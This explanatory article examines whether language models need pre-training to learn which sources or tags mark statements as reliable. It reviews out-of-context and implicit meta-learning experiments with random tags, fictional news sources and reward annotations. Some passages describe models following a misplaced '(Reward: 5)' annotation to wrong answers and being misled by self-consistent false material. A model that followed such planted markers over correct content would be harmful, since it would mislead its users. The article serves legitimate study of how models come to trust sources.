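# Do language models need pre-training to learn what marks a statement as true?

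## What the question means and what pre-training could supply

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. After "The square root of 4 is", a good model puts most of the probability on "2". A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. These models learn from text that contains plenty of errors, yet their answers to factual questions are mostly right. This may be a result of pre-training, their first long pass over general text, which could have taught them facts and some distinction between truth and falsehood. Alternatively, a network without pre-training may be able to learn the same behavior from a small dataset in which some statements are reliable and others are not.

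### How a network starts and how it learns

A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network's predictions are close to noise. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the training program feeds in the start of a passage, the model predicts the next token, and the program slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. This measure doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one.

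Pre-training is this routine applied to an enormous body of general text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as learning about language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens. Fine-tuning continues the routine with an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with suitable responses. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and trains only on the chosen dataset.

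So by the end, a model trained from scratch has learned whatever its dataset could teach. It has not seen the encyclopaedias, novels and forum arguments that pre-training would supply, and the question is whether anything in that broad text is necessary for learning what marks a statement as true.

### A definition in the prompt and a definition in the training data

Suppose someone invents the string "xyz" as an alias for Cleopatra. They could put it in a prompt such as "xyz is Cleopatra. What did xyz do?" A capable model answers that xyz was a queen, but it cannot do so without the first sentence. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning, in which performance improves because of what is in the prompt, with no update to the weights.

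Suppose a model is trained on a document that says only "xyz is Cleopatra", and a user later types just "What did xyz do?" If the model answers "queen", it must have stored the connection in its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. This is called out-of-context learning, a term from an early version of *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024). *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses a similar term, out-of-context reasoning, more narrowly, for reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning, none of which appears in the prompt. Evans's example is a model that names the winner of the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out any steps. The question about xyz also takes some reasoning, since the model must connect the alias to Cleopatra and Cleopatra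 to her occupation.

The difference matters when sources vary in reliability. If a prompt puts a label such as "from an unreliable source" next to a definition, the model can take the label into account. In the out-of-context case, the prompt contains neither the label nor the definition, so the label can only matter if it changed what the model learned from that document or if it affects how the model later uses what it stored. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a model internalises a statement to the extent that it answers related questions as if the statement were true. A model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a tourist to go to Rome to see it. People learn to trust a Wikipedia article more than an anonymous post on the message board 4chan, and a model that did the same would internalise the article more.

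### Three things pre-training might supply

Anyone who holds that pre-training makes this possible could have one of three contributions in mind, and they call for different tests.

The most obvious thing pre-training could supply is knowledge of facts. For example, the training data might contain the definition "xyz is Cleopatra" and, in a separate document, the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". A learner can tell that the two agree only if it has already learned that Cleopatra was a queen. Likewise, it can tell that "abc is Socrates" conflicts with an answer that places abc in the United Kingdom only if it has learned that Socrates never lived there. To a network with random weights, both pairs are arbitrary strings. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments, in which random tags mark definitions as reliable or unreliable, assume such knowledge.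 Next-token prediction is well suited to providing it. To predict the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", in Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model has to learn who wrote the book.

However, reciting a fact may not be enough. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can use to infer other things, from inert facts, which it can repeat but not build on in a given task. A question about an alias plausibly requires an active fact, because the word "Cleopatra" doesn't appear in the question.

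Pre-training also teaches the meanings of words. General text is full of expressions like "true", "false", "is not" and "contrary to popular belief", so a pre-trained model has already learned how people use them to mark what is reliable. If a researcher labels statements "true" and "false" and the model treats them differently, the result may show only that the model has learned English. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore avoid even the word "define". They begin each definition with a define tag, a random six-character string whose significance the model can learn only from the experiment's data. This precaution rules out only prior knowledge of the tag's meaning, and a pre-trained model can still use the facts and anything else it learned in pre-training.

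That "whatever else" might include a general internal distinction between true and false, which is separate from knowledge of facts. A program could use a table of countries and capitals to reject Rome as the capital of France, but nothing in the table connects that mistake with a mistake in arithmetic. Pre-trained models seem to make this connection. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a single boundary in the models' internal states, with "2 + 2 = 4" on one side and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other. If pre-training supplies such a boundary, a model learning a new tag need only attach it to a distinction it already draws.

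Herrmann and Levinstein require more for an internal representation of truth. The model must tag sentences internally as true or false and also use the tag to work out its output. They list accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as separate requirements, each a matter of degree, so a representation could sort statements accurately but play no part in the model's answers. They also reply to the objection that a system built only to predict sequences cannot really know anything. They point out that the objection rests on an inference from a system's goal to the means it uses to reach that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains. The reply is sound, but it establishes only that a text predictor *could* track truth.

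Instead of learning what marks a statement as true, a model could learn what makes it sound true, which is easier. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) distinguishes the two. "The Renaissance began in Japan" and "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" both sound false, but the second is true. A model that learned only plausibility would classify most everyday statements correctly but get the Mercury statement wrong, so a test made up of everyday statements would not reveal the problem.

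### What "true" means in these experiments

These networks have only text, or strings that stand in for text, and cannot check a statement against the world, so the experimenters define truth by what is in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count a definition as true if it is consistent with the question-and-answer pairs elsewhere in the data. Because "xyz" is a random string with no identity outside the data, only those answers can make a definition of it right or wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in training as the true one.

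Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, has a stronger basis for distinguishing true from false, because a mathematical derivation is correct or incorrect regardless of how often it appears. Krestnikov still cautions that "models compress text, not reality".

These notions can differ from truth in the ordinary sense. If nine in ten documents in a body of text say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and every quiz answer in it fits that claim, then the claim is true by both frequency and consistency. The same holds for a popular misconception, or for a conspiracy theory whose believers write a great deal and agree with one another.

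Correspondence with the world is the largest omission, but there are others. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their simplified data lack the logical ties between real statements. For example, if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and nobody is both alive and dead. Reasons for belief are also missing, as is the difference between a lie and an honest mistake.

The thin notion of truth is useful in experiments because an experimenter can set consistency or frequency exactly, which nobody can do for the truth of the whole internet. It also resembles what a pre-trained model had to work with, since that model learned from text too and its main guide was agreement within the text. But when an experiment based on this notion shows that a network can learn to tell true from false, it shows only that the network can learn to tell statements that fit the data from statements that don't.

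### Four questions in place of one

The question "Do language models need pre-training to learn what marks a statement as true?" combines four questions, and answering yes to one does not imply yes to the others.

*Can an untrained model learn that a marker predicts consistency?* Suppose that definitions after one define tag always fit the answers and definitions after another never do. Learning this much means learning an association, and training directly rewards it because relying on the definitions that fit lowers the model's error on the answers.

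*Can it then learn differently from newly marked text?* After the first stage, the network trains on definitions of new aliases, which carry the old tags but come without questions. The network can lower its error at this stage only by predicting the definitions themselves, and internalising the reliably tagged ones more doesn't help. If the network does so anyway, its earlier training has changed how it learns, which is called implicit meta-learning. This is much more surprising than learning an association, because a network could easily learn which tag went with good definitions and still absorb every new definition equally.

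Whether a language model can form a truth direction is a question about its activations. These are the numbers it computes at each layer, which can be written as a vector *h*. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum, *w·h* + *b*, and predicts "true" if the result is positive. If one fixed *w* separates true statements from false ones, it gives a truth direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a successful probe does not necessarily mean that the model relies on the feature.

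One question is whether the training objective itself favours correct answers. Suppose each problem appears in the data twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and the model gives probability *p* to the right answer and 1 − *p* to the wrong one. Its average error is −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = ½, so a model that reproduces this data perfectly does not favour the right answer. One half is therefore the frequency-matching null, and only a result above it would count as a preference for correct answers. Such a preference would have to come from something other than frequency, perhaps from correct answers being easier to learn because they follow a rule. If the objective does not itself favour correct answers, any tendency of a pre-trained model to favour true statements must come from the make-up of the text it was trained on.

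### "Not necessary" and "not used"

Even if a network trained from scratch succeeds at one of these tasks, large pre-trained models may still rely on prior knowledge.

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) apply a distinction from the philosophy of science to a related debate. A how-possibly explanation shows one way something could come about, while a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that really produces it. Their example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter move around a grid according to a mild preference for having some neighbours of their own kind. The grid ends up segregated. This result undermined the belief that segregated housing *requires* strong prejudice, but did not show that prejudice was absent from any real city.

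Linguists have had a similar argument over whether learning grammar requires innate knowledge. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), language models show that a statistical learner can pick up syntactic rules without innate grammar, but children learn in very different conditions, with far more interaction and a body. The models' abilities therefore don't settle how children learn grammar.

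If a model trained from scratch learns what marks a statement as true, then pre-training is not necessary for the task. A pre-trained model given the same tags may still learn it differently and faster, by using facts or a distinction it has already learned. To find out, a researcher has to examine or alter that model. Ravfogel and colleagues present the mechanism in their own small network as one of probably several that could produce a truth direction. A failure from scratch would not show that pre-training is necessary, because the network may have been too small or trained too briefly.

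Suzuki and Sugawara add that a counterexample of this kind is convincing only if people who know the field find the scenario credible. For networks trained from scratch, that depends largely on the task. Researchers can choose a task in which the dataset teaches everything that a definition implies, such as one about small whole numbers. But if a definition mentions Cleopatra, the model must have learned about her somewhere, and for a pre-trained model the obvious source is pre-training.

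## Reliable and unreliable tags in pre-trained models

The definitions in the main experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention people such as Cleopatra, and the model that learned from them was already pre-trained. The experiment therefore can't show by itself that pre-training is unnecessary, but it does establish the effect that an untrained network would have to reproduce.

The model was Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion weights. It belongs to the Pythia family of language models, which differ in size but were all pre-trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a type of network that can use all the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

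### The people, the aliases and the tags

The facts come from a database of notable people who lived between 3500 BC and 2018. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers and wrote six questions about each person's gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced most of the names with aliases, each a random string of five characters. Their published examples shorten the aliases to three letters.

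The questions and answers in this design must not make the definitions unnecessary. Knowing that "nml" stands for Steve Jobs hardly helps with "When did nml announce iPhone 4s?", because the phone already determines the date. A birth date of 20 July 356 BC points to Alexander the Great without any definition. So the questions leave out events like the iPhone announcement, and the answers round dates before 1900 to the century and dates from 1900 to 1999 to the decade.

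Each definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". One tag represents a reliable source and another an unreliable one. The design also worked when the tag came before an ordinary sentence, such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra."

Each definition is a separate document, and so is each question with its answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues padded each document to a fixed length instead of packing several into one input. Packing could have put a definition next to a question about the same alias, and the model could have used the definition as part of the prompt.

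They divided the 4,000 people at random into eight groups, four for each stage of fine-tuning:

| Stage | People | Definition in the training data | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | Reliable tag, consistent | Five of six, under the alias |
| First | 1,000 | Unreliable tag, inconsistent | Five of six, under the alias |
| First | 400 | None | Five of six, under the alias |
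| First | 400 | None | Five of six, under the real name |
| Second | 320 | Reliable tag, consistent | None |
| Second | 320 | Unreliable tag, consistent | None |
| Second | 320 | New tag, consistent | None |
| Second | 240 | None | None |

In the second stage, all the definitions are consistent, including those with the unreliable tag. Training includes no questions about these people, so "consistent" here means that the definitions agree with the answers in the final test.

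### The first stage

*Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), the first full version of the work, gives an example in which a definition with the reliable tag links the alias xyz to Cleopatra. Other documents contain questions and answers about what xyz did (queen), when xyz was born (1st century BC) and where xyz lived (Egypt). A model that connects xyz with Cleopatra will predict these answers better, so training rewards the connection.

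A definition with the unreliable tag links the alias abc to Socrates. The answers about abc are "the UK", "19th century" and "king". They are consistent with one another because they describe another real person in the database, but they don't fit Socrates. A model that relied on this definition would predict the answers worse.

For each person, one of the six questions is held out of the training data for testing. The score is exact match, the share of questions on which the model's answer matches one of the accepted answers. After 20 passes through the data, the model scored highest on aliases with reliable definitions, lower on aliases with no definition, and slightly lower still on aliases with unreliable definitions. So the model had partly absorbed the false definitions too, although they could only mislead it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the model simply associates "abc"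 with "Socrates" because the two appear next to each other in a training document.

The model seems to have learned the unreliable definitions about as well as the reliable ones. Training error was essentially the same for both tags, so the model could reproduce "abc Socrates" about as well as "xyz Cleopatra". The difference between the tags appeared only when the model had to answer a new question about the alias.

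A definition also could not have helped much. At most, it gives the model the person's real name, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues included 400 people whose real names stayed in the questions. The model scored only a little higher on them than on aliases without definitions. Five answers about a person already make the sixth easier to guess. For example, someone born in the 18th century died in the 18th or the 19th.

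### The second stage

Up to this point, the model had done only what training rewarded. In the second stage, it trained for ten more passes on definitions of new aliases for new people, with no questions about them. In the worked example, the reliable tag introduces "bgn Darwin" and the unreliable tag introduces "qwe Curie". Before this training, the model answers "king" when asked what bgn did, which is a sensible guess because so many people in the first stage were royalty. Afterwards, it answers "scientist". When asked about qwe, it still answers "king", even though Curie was a scientist and the definition was correct.

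The actual results are less clear-cut than the example. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured a difference in averages, with the model answering more questions correctly about aliases with the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable tag. They describe such differences as "small but significant" and show them as curves, without a table of scores. The model also gets some answers right about aliases it has never seen, because questions about gender or occupation have few likely answers. A raw score is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned from a definition, and the comparison between tags matters more.

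Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the whole experiment 20 times, each time with new aliases and tags and a new division of the people into groups. A tag that the model happened to treat as reliable, or a group of unusually easy celebrities, would have affected one run and not the average. The tags are meaningless strings, so any systematic difference between them must come from the first stage.

This is implicit meta-learning: nothing in the second stage rewarded the difference, and the model again predicted the definitions equally well for both tags.

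Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model on all the data together instead of in separate stages, and the effect was just as strong. They consider this version less clean because the model is still learning about the tags while it learns the definitions used to test them.

### Asking for the name, and a tag with no history

Questions about occupation or nationality measure internalisation indirectly. A more direct test, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call entity attribution, is to ask "What is the name of xyz?", who xyz is, or what xyz means or stands for. This test is also harder, because the training data contains no questions of this type.

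Scores were lower overall, but they were again higher for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one in both stages, and the gap was substantially larger than on the ordinary questions. For an alias like abc, the model sometimes gave the name in the false definition, Socrates, though less often than it gave the correct name for an alias like xyz. It never named the person whom the answers about abc actually described. This failure is less serious because five rounded facts will often fit several people, but the model still had not replaced the false identity with the right one.

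A gap between the two tags may have arisen because the first stage taught the model to absorb more from the reliable tag, or because it taught the model to absorb less from the unreliable tag, which had been wrong every time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a tag in the second stage that the model had never seen, which can help to separate these explanations. On the name questions, the model learned the names better from the new tag than from either of the others, even though the reliable tag had always been right.

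This result fits poorly with the word "trust" in the paper's title. A person who trusts a newspaper believes it more readily than a leaflet from a stranger, but on the name questions the model did the reverse. One possible explanation is that the first stage made the model learn less from any familiar tag, and much less from the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they are unsure how to explain the finding. When they trained on all the data in one stage, the order changed and the reliable tag did better than the new one. "Trust" is therefore a safe word for comparing a tag that has a good record with one that has a bad record. The two-stage experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that the model learns more from a tag with a good record than from a tag with no record.

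### How reliable the tag has to be

In the main experiment, the tags perfectly predict which definitions are consistent, but no real source is perfectly reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore varied the tags' reliability, α, in the first stage. α is the share of aliases with the reliable tag whose definitions are consistent, and also the share of aliases with the unreliable tag whose definitions are inconsistent. The main experiment uses α = 1. At α = 0.9, one in ten definitions with the reliable tag is inconsistent, and one in ten with the unreliable tag is consistent. At α = 0.5, half the definitions with each tag are consistent, so the tags carry no information.

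When α was 0.5, the difference between the tags vanished on the name questions. The model still did better with consistent definitions than with inconsistent ones, because the questions in the first stage encouraged this. This is one of the most useful results in the paper because the setup keeps the random strings, the aliases and the famous people, and removes only the link between tag and consistency. It shows that the model did not bring a preference for one of the strings from pre-training.

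The gap between the tags grew as α rose. At α = 0.95, the model internalised incorrect definitions with the usually reliable tag more than correct definitions with the usually unreliable tag. For example, the usually reliable tag might introduce an alias as Mozart when the training answers about that alias describe someone else. The tag's record outweighed the five training answers that contradicted the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mention a related danger, that widespread material such as conspiracy theories could be self-consistent enough to seem reliable and so mislead a model.

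At about the same time, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) also varied the reliability of sources in *Taken out of context*. They took the term "out-of-context" from *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, the workshop paper that first reported the tag experiment. The group wanted to know how a model might learn facts about itself from training documents, some of which would be outdated or dishonest. They used the largest version of GPT-3, a pre-trained OpenAI model with 175 billion weights.

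They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also contained descriptions without a source, and these agreed with one outlet or the other. The reliability of TechNews was the share of these unattributed descriptions that matched it. Berglund and colleagues then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do and counted how often it gave the TechNews version. The averages over five runs were:

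| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model clearly learned which outlet was usually right and applied this to chatbots for which it had no other evidence, even at 75% reliability. The design is weaker than the random tags in one respect. "TechNews" and "BusinessNews" are meaningful names, and a pre-trained model may expect a technology outlet to know more about chatbots. The 60% in the last row, where neither outlet was more reliable, could reflect this expectation or be partly chance. TechNews was the better source in every other row, so the expectation would have helped there. But it can't explain the rise from 60% to 92% and above, because the names stayed the same.

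The model in this experiment also had to choose between two descriptions of each chatbot, both seen in a single round of fine-tuning, whereas Pythia saw one definition per alias. It only had to recall what each chatbot does. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to act as the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) varies reliability in finer steps, using pre-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Jia and Wu fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions in which an annotation, such as "(Reward: 5)", marked the correct option with a probability between 0.5 and 1. The models were always trained to give the correct answer. At test time, Jia and Wu moved the annotation to a wrong option and counted how often the models followed it. On mathematics questions, this rate rose steeply with the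 annotation's reliability in training, and the midpoint of the rise was at a reliability of about 0.86 to 0.94. The word in the annotation hardly mattered for learning. After training with a perfectly reliable "(Florp: 5)", the models followed it to a wrong option on 99 to 100% of common-sense test questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried a version of their design that puts each definition directly in front of the question. Unlike the α sweep, this version tests in-context learning, because the annotation is in the prompt when the model answers. Without any further training, the model relied on definitions with the reliable tag for new aliases and ignored those with the unreliable tag.

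Jia and Wu add a warning about markers that already mean something to a model. One of their models, trained only on general instructions, never saw an annotated question but still followed the misplaced annotation in 59.7% of its answers. They suggest that training on annotated questions may partly bring out a tendency the model already had. This is much less of a concern with random tags and a condition at α = 0.5.

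### The order of the words

In the standard definitions, the tag comes first, then the alias, then the name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders. On the name questions, implicit meta-learning appeared only in the two orders that end with the name. In the three orders that put the name before the alias, the model could hardly answer these questions.

This fits the reversal curse, a known weakness of language models in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Berglund and colleagues describe a model that trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" but did not produce the name when given "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". This is understandable because models learn by predicting the next token. A model learns to predict Cleopatra after xyz from "xyz Cleopatra", and xyz after Cleopatra from "Cleopatra xyz". The test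 questions contain the alias and the answer is the person, so only training on "xyz Cleopatra" helps.

The remaining order, alias then name then tag, showed no effect on the name questions and a weaker but statistically clear one on the ordinary questions (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸). When the tag comes last, the model has to predict the name before reading the tag, so the tag has fewer ways to influence what the model learns. In the order name, alias, tag, the two tags seemed to differ on the ordinary questions in the second stage, although they had not differed significantly in the first (p = 0.14). Scores for the unreliable tag also fell during the second stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different mechanism in this case.

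Because of the dependence on order, "internalise" can only mean something narrow here. The model has a link from the alias to the person, and the tag affects how well that link works when the model answers a question. Someone who believed that xyz is Cleopatra could use the belief in both directions, whichever name they had heard first.

### Other sizes, other models and other facts

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. They had expected this, because the task requires facts about famous people and larger models have learned more of them. But larger models may also be better at learning from tags, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The effect doesn't always require 1 billion weights, since a far smaller network trained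 from scratch on a task about numbers also shows a weak effect.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also replaced the people with about 6,900 films, books and other creative works, and asked, for example, who published a work or where its story is set. Across 30 runs, Pythia-2.8B again learned more from the reliable tag. The gap on ordinary questions appeared smaller than with famous people, which they attributed to the harder dataset.

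The effect also appeared in the larger versions of GPT-Neo, an open family of models built along the lines of GPT-3, and in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. On the creative works, only the largest GPT-Neo showed it. One would expect this if the effect depends on the model having learned the facts, because even a fairly large model may have learned who Darwin was but not who published a minor novel.

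The evidence from T5-3B is much less clear. Unlike the other models, T5 has one part that reads an input and another that writes the output. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the tag and alias as the input and the name as the output. In their main text they count T5 as a successful replication, but the results in their appendix are more doubtful. With a single stage of training, something like the effect seemed to be present while accuracy was falling, and they write that "it is not clear what is actually going on". With two stages and famous people, the first-stage difference between the tags was barely visible. They say a further effect was clearly present in that run. They call it in-context learning, but this design rules that out, so they probably meant implicit meta-learning. With two stages and creative works, they saw neither a first-stage difference nor implicit meta-learning. The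 results for Pythia, GPT-Neo and Llama 2 are solid enough without T5, but those models all have the same basic architecture.

### Where the experiment uses pre-trained facts

Random tags do not erase the model's knowledge of facts, which it needs at three points. As in the examples of Cleopatra and Socrates, the model can work out which tag is reliable only if it already has some knowledge of the people in the first stage.

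The held-out question requires facts as well. If it asks when xyz died, the training data don't contain the answer under either name. The model can guess from the other five answers, but to benefit from the definition it must recall when Cleopatra died.

The second stage depends even more on pre-training. The new aliases stand for people who did not appear in the first stage, and each alias has only a definition. The fine-tuning data don't include the fact that Darwin was a scientist or that he was British. If the model answers six questions about bgn better after reading "bgn Darwin", nearly all of the improvement must come from what it learned about Darwin in pre-training. The name questions require less of this knowledge, because the model can answer "Darwin" without knowing anything about him. But by then it has already used facts about other people to learn which tag to rely on.

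A network with random weights could learn little from the same data. It might learn a few regularities, such as that people called Elizabeth are usually women, because 400 of the people in the first stage keep their real names. Otherwise the two tags would be almost equally useful, much as they are at α = 0.5.

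## The tag experiment in models trained from scratch

To run the tag experiment without pre-training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed a task in which the training data alone can show whether a definition is right. They replaced the famous people with the whole numbers from 0 to 99. Each alias stands for a number, and each question consists of an alias and a list of eight numbers. The answer is "Yes" if the alias's number is in the list and "No" if it isn't.

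### A true and a false definition

The xyz rows below use the paper's own example. The abc rows are an invented example in the same format, where abc is defined as 17 but the answers in the data match a value of 63.

| Definition | List in the question | Answer in the data | Answer if the definition were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag, xyz, 42 | 2 31 95 42 8 27 6 74 | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable tag, xyz, 42 | 2 1 7 9 5 8 0 3 | No | No |
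| Unreliable tag, abc, 17 | 5 63 20 88 41 9 72 30 | Yes | No |
| Unreliable tag, abc, 17 | 17 4 56 90 33 61 2 78 | No | Yes |
| Unreliable tag, abc, 17 | 12 85 3 47 66 29 91 50 | No | No |

A learner can check the definition of xyz by looking for 42 in each list. The first list contains it and the second doesn't, so both answers agree with the definition. When the learner checks abc the same way by looking for 17, both answers contradict the definition, because 17 is missing from a list that gets a "Yes" and present in a list that gets a "No".

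None of this requires a fact from outside the data, whereas in the Socrates example the learner had to know where he lived. Here the learner only has to know that the "42" in the definition is the same symbol as the "42" in the list. It doesn't have to know that 42 is even or that it comes after 41. Replacing the numbers with a hundred random strings would make the task no harder.

The last row of the table shows a false definition that happens to give the right answer, which is common when the answer is "No". If the lists are random, a list without 63 also lacks 17 about 92% of the time (91/99), so the false definition usually gives the right answer. When the answer is "Yes", it is right only about 7% of the time (7/99), when 17 is among the other seven numbers. Since half the questions have the answer "Yes", a learner that relied completely on false definitions would score about 49.5%,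 roughly chance, while one that relied on true definitions would score 100%. Training therefore rewards the network for using definitions with the reliable tag, but not for using the others.

### The network and its training

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model from random weights, using the architecture of Pythia-70M, a much smaller member of the Pythia family. About 19 million of its weights lie outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back.

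They also built their own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. In the number task, it has a single token for each tag, alias and number, and for each of the words "Yes" and "No". An ordinary tokenizer would split an alias, which is a random string, into several tokens, and the network would have to learn that they belong together.

The dataset has 8,000 aliases. In the first stage, 3,200 of them (40%) have consistent definitions with the reliable tag, and another 3,200 have inconsistent definitions with the unreliable tag. Each of these aliases also has 12 questions in the training data, six with the answer "Yes" and six with "No". In the second stage, the network trains on definitions of 1,600 new aliases, 800 (10%) with each tag, without any questions about them. All the new definitions are consistent with the answers in the final test. The network trains for 100 passes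 through the first dataset and 40 through the second.

With 8,000 aliases and only 100 numbers, each number has 80 aliases on average. So the second stage introduces new aliases for numbers that have already appeared many times in training. This is the main difference from the experiment with people, where information about new people such as Darwin had to come from pre-training. A network only has to learn how to find 42 in a list, which it can do from first-stage questions about other aliases for 42.

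### A weak effect, and when it disappears

The final test has equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. After the second stage, the networks were more accurate on questions about aliases with the reliable tag than on those about aliases with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect "weak (yet very statistically significant)" and plot it as curves, but they don't state the size of the gap. The first full version of the paper, from 2023, reported the effect without calling it weak.

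A gap can be both weak and significant, because "weak" refers to its size and "significant" to how unlikely it is that chance produced it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained 50 networks, and an average over 50 runs has about a seventh of the random error of a single run (1/√50). The average can therefore clearly show a gap that would be too small to trust in one run.

The result answers two of the four questions within the broad question about pre-training. A network that has never trained on general text can learn that a marker predicts consistency. It can then learn more from new statements with that marker, although nothing in the second stage rewards it for doing so. Prior knowledge of the tags can't explain this, because each tag starts as a token with random weights and no meaning.

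Krasheninnikov and colleagues left the third, unfamiliar tag out of this experiment. We therefore don't know whether a network trained from scratch would also learn more from it than from a reliable tag, as the pre-trained model did on the name questions.

The effect also depends on how many questions the network gets. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues raised the number above 12 per alias, the networks easily reached 99% on held-out questions about first-stage aliases, but consistent definitions made no difference in either stage.

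Twelve questions are enough for a perfect reasoner to identify the number without a definition. One list with the answer "Yes" reduces the hundred candidates to eight. If the lists are random, a second such list leaves an average of about 0.5 wrong candidates (7 × 7/99), and a third leaves almost none. Six of them identify the number nearly every time. But a network that learns through small adjustments to its weights evidently doesn't extract all of this information from 12 examples. A definition that gives the number is a shortcut, which the network can do without if it gets more questions.

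The second stage is more informative because definitions are the only evidence there about the new aliases. A network that had learned to use definitions in general would have benefited from them, however well it had done on the old aliases. These networks did not benefit. They had seen thousands of definitions, but using them had brought almost no benefit, and the networks had not learned to connect a definition with an answer. The training data therefore needs more than a reliable tag and an unreliable one. The reliable definitions must also help the network predict something it can't yet predict well without them.

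### The same experiment with images

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version without text, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In this version, each alias is one of a billion possible three-by-three grids of digits, and it stands for a grid of letters. In one of their examples, the rows 666, 820 and 090 stand for the rows AAB, ABA and BAA.

A definition is an image of the nine digits with a tag along the top, which is a strip of black and white squares in a random pattern. The network has to output all nine letters. A question is an image of the same nine digits with a thin border around one of them, and the network has to output only the letter for that position. In the example, if the border is around the middle digit of the bottom row, the correct answer is A.

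The network was ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, which has 28.6 million weights. Unlike a transformer, it is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It trained on about 15 million images (120,000 steps of 128 images each). Each image combined digits drawn afresh from the collection, so the network almost certainly never saw the same image twice. The test used handwriting that was not in the training data.

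For each alias that had questions in training, the questions covered only eight of the nine positions. The network could learn the letter at the remaining position only from the definition.

With at least 50 pairs of digit grids and letter grids, the network did "much better" on new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag, and the gap grew with the number of pairs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't explain the threshold. With only a few pairs, memorising each one separately may be easier for a network than learning what the tag predicts.

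This effect seems larger than the one in the number task, and the held-out position may be part of the reason. In the number task, twelve lists contain enough evidence to work out an alias's number, and a network given more lists stopped using definitions. But if the letters in a grid are independent of one another, no number of questions about eight positions will reveal the ninth, so the network always needs the reliable definitions.

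The image version is weaker evidence about training from scratch than the number task, for two reasons. The network trained on everything in one stage instead of two, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't explicitly say that it started from random weights. The second point is minor, because a network already trained on photographs would be better at recognising shapes but would have learned nothing about which letters belong to which digits, or about sources, statements and truth.

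### Why the weak effect doesn't measure the value of pre-training

It is tempting to compare the weak effect in the number task with the clearer one in Pythia-2.8B and to attribute the difference to pre-training. The two experiments differ in too many other ways:

| | People | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pre-trained | Random weights |
| Size | 2.8 billion weights | Pythia-70M design |
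| Alias | String of five characters, usually several tokens | One token |
| Aliases or people | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Training questions per alias | 5 | 12 |
| Passes, first and second stage | 20 and 10 | 100 and 40 |
| Answers | A word, name or date | Yes or No |
| Runs | 20 | 50 |

Any of these could change the size of the effect. For example, the effect with famous people became noticeable in pre-trained Pythia models only at 1 billion weights, so a weak result is unsurprising in a network many times smaller, whether or not it was pre-trained.

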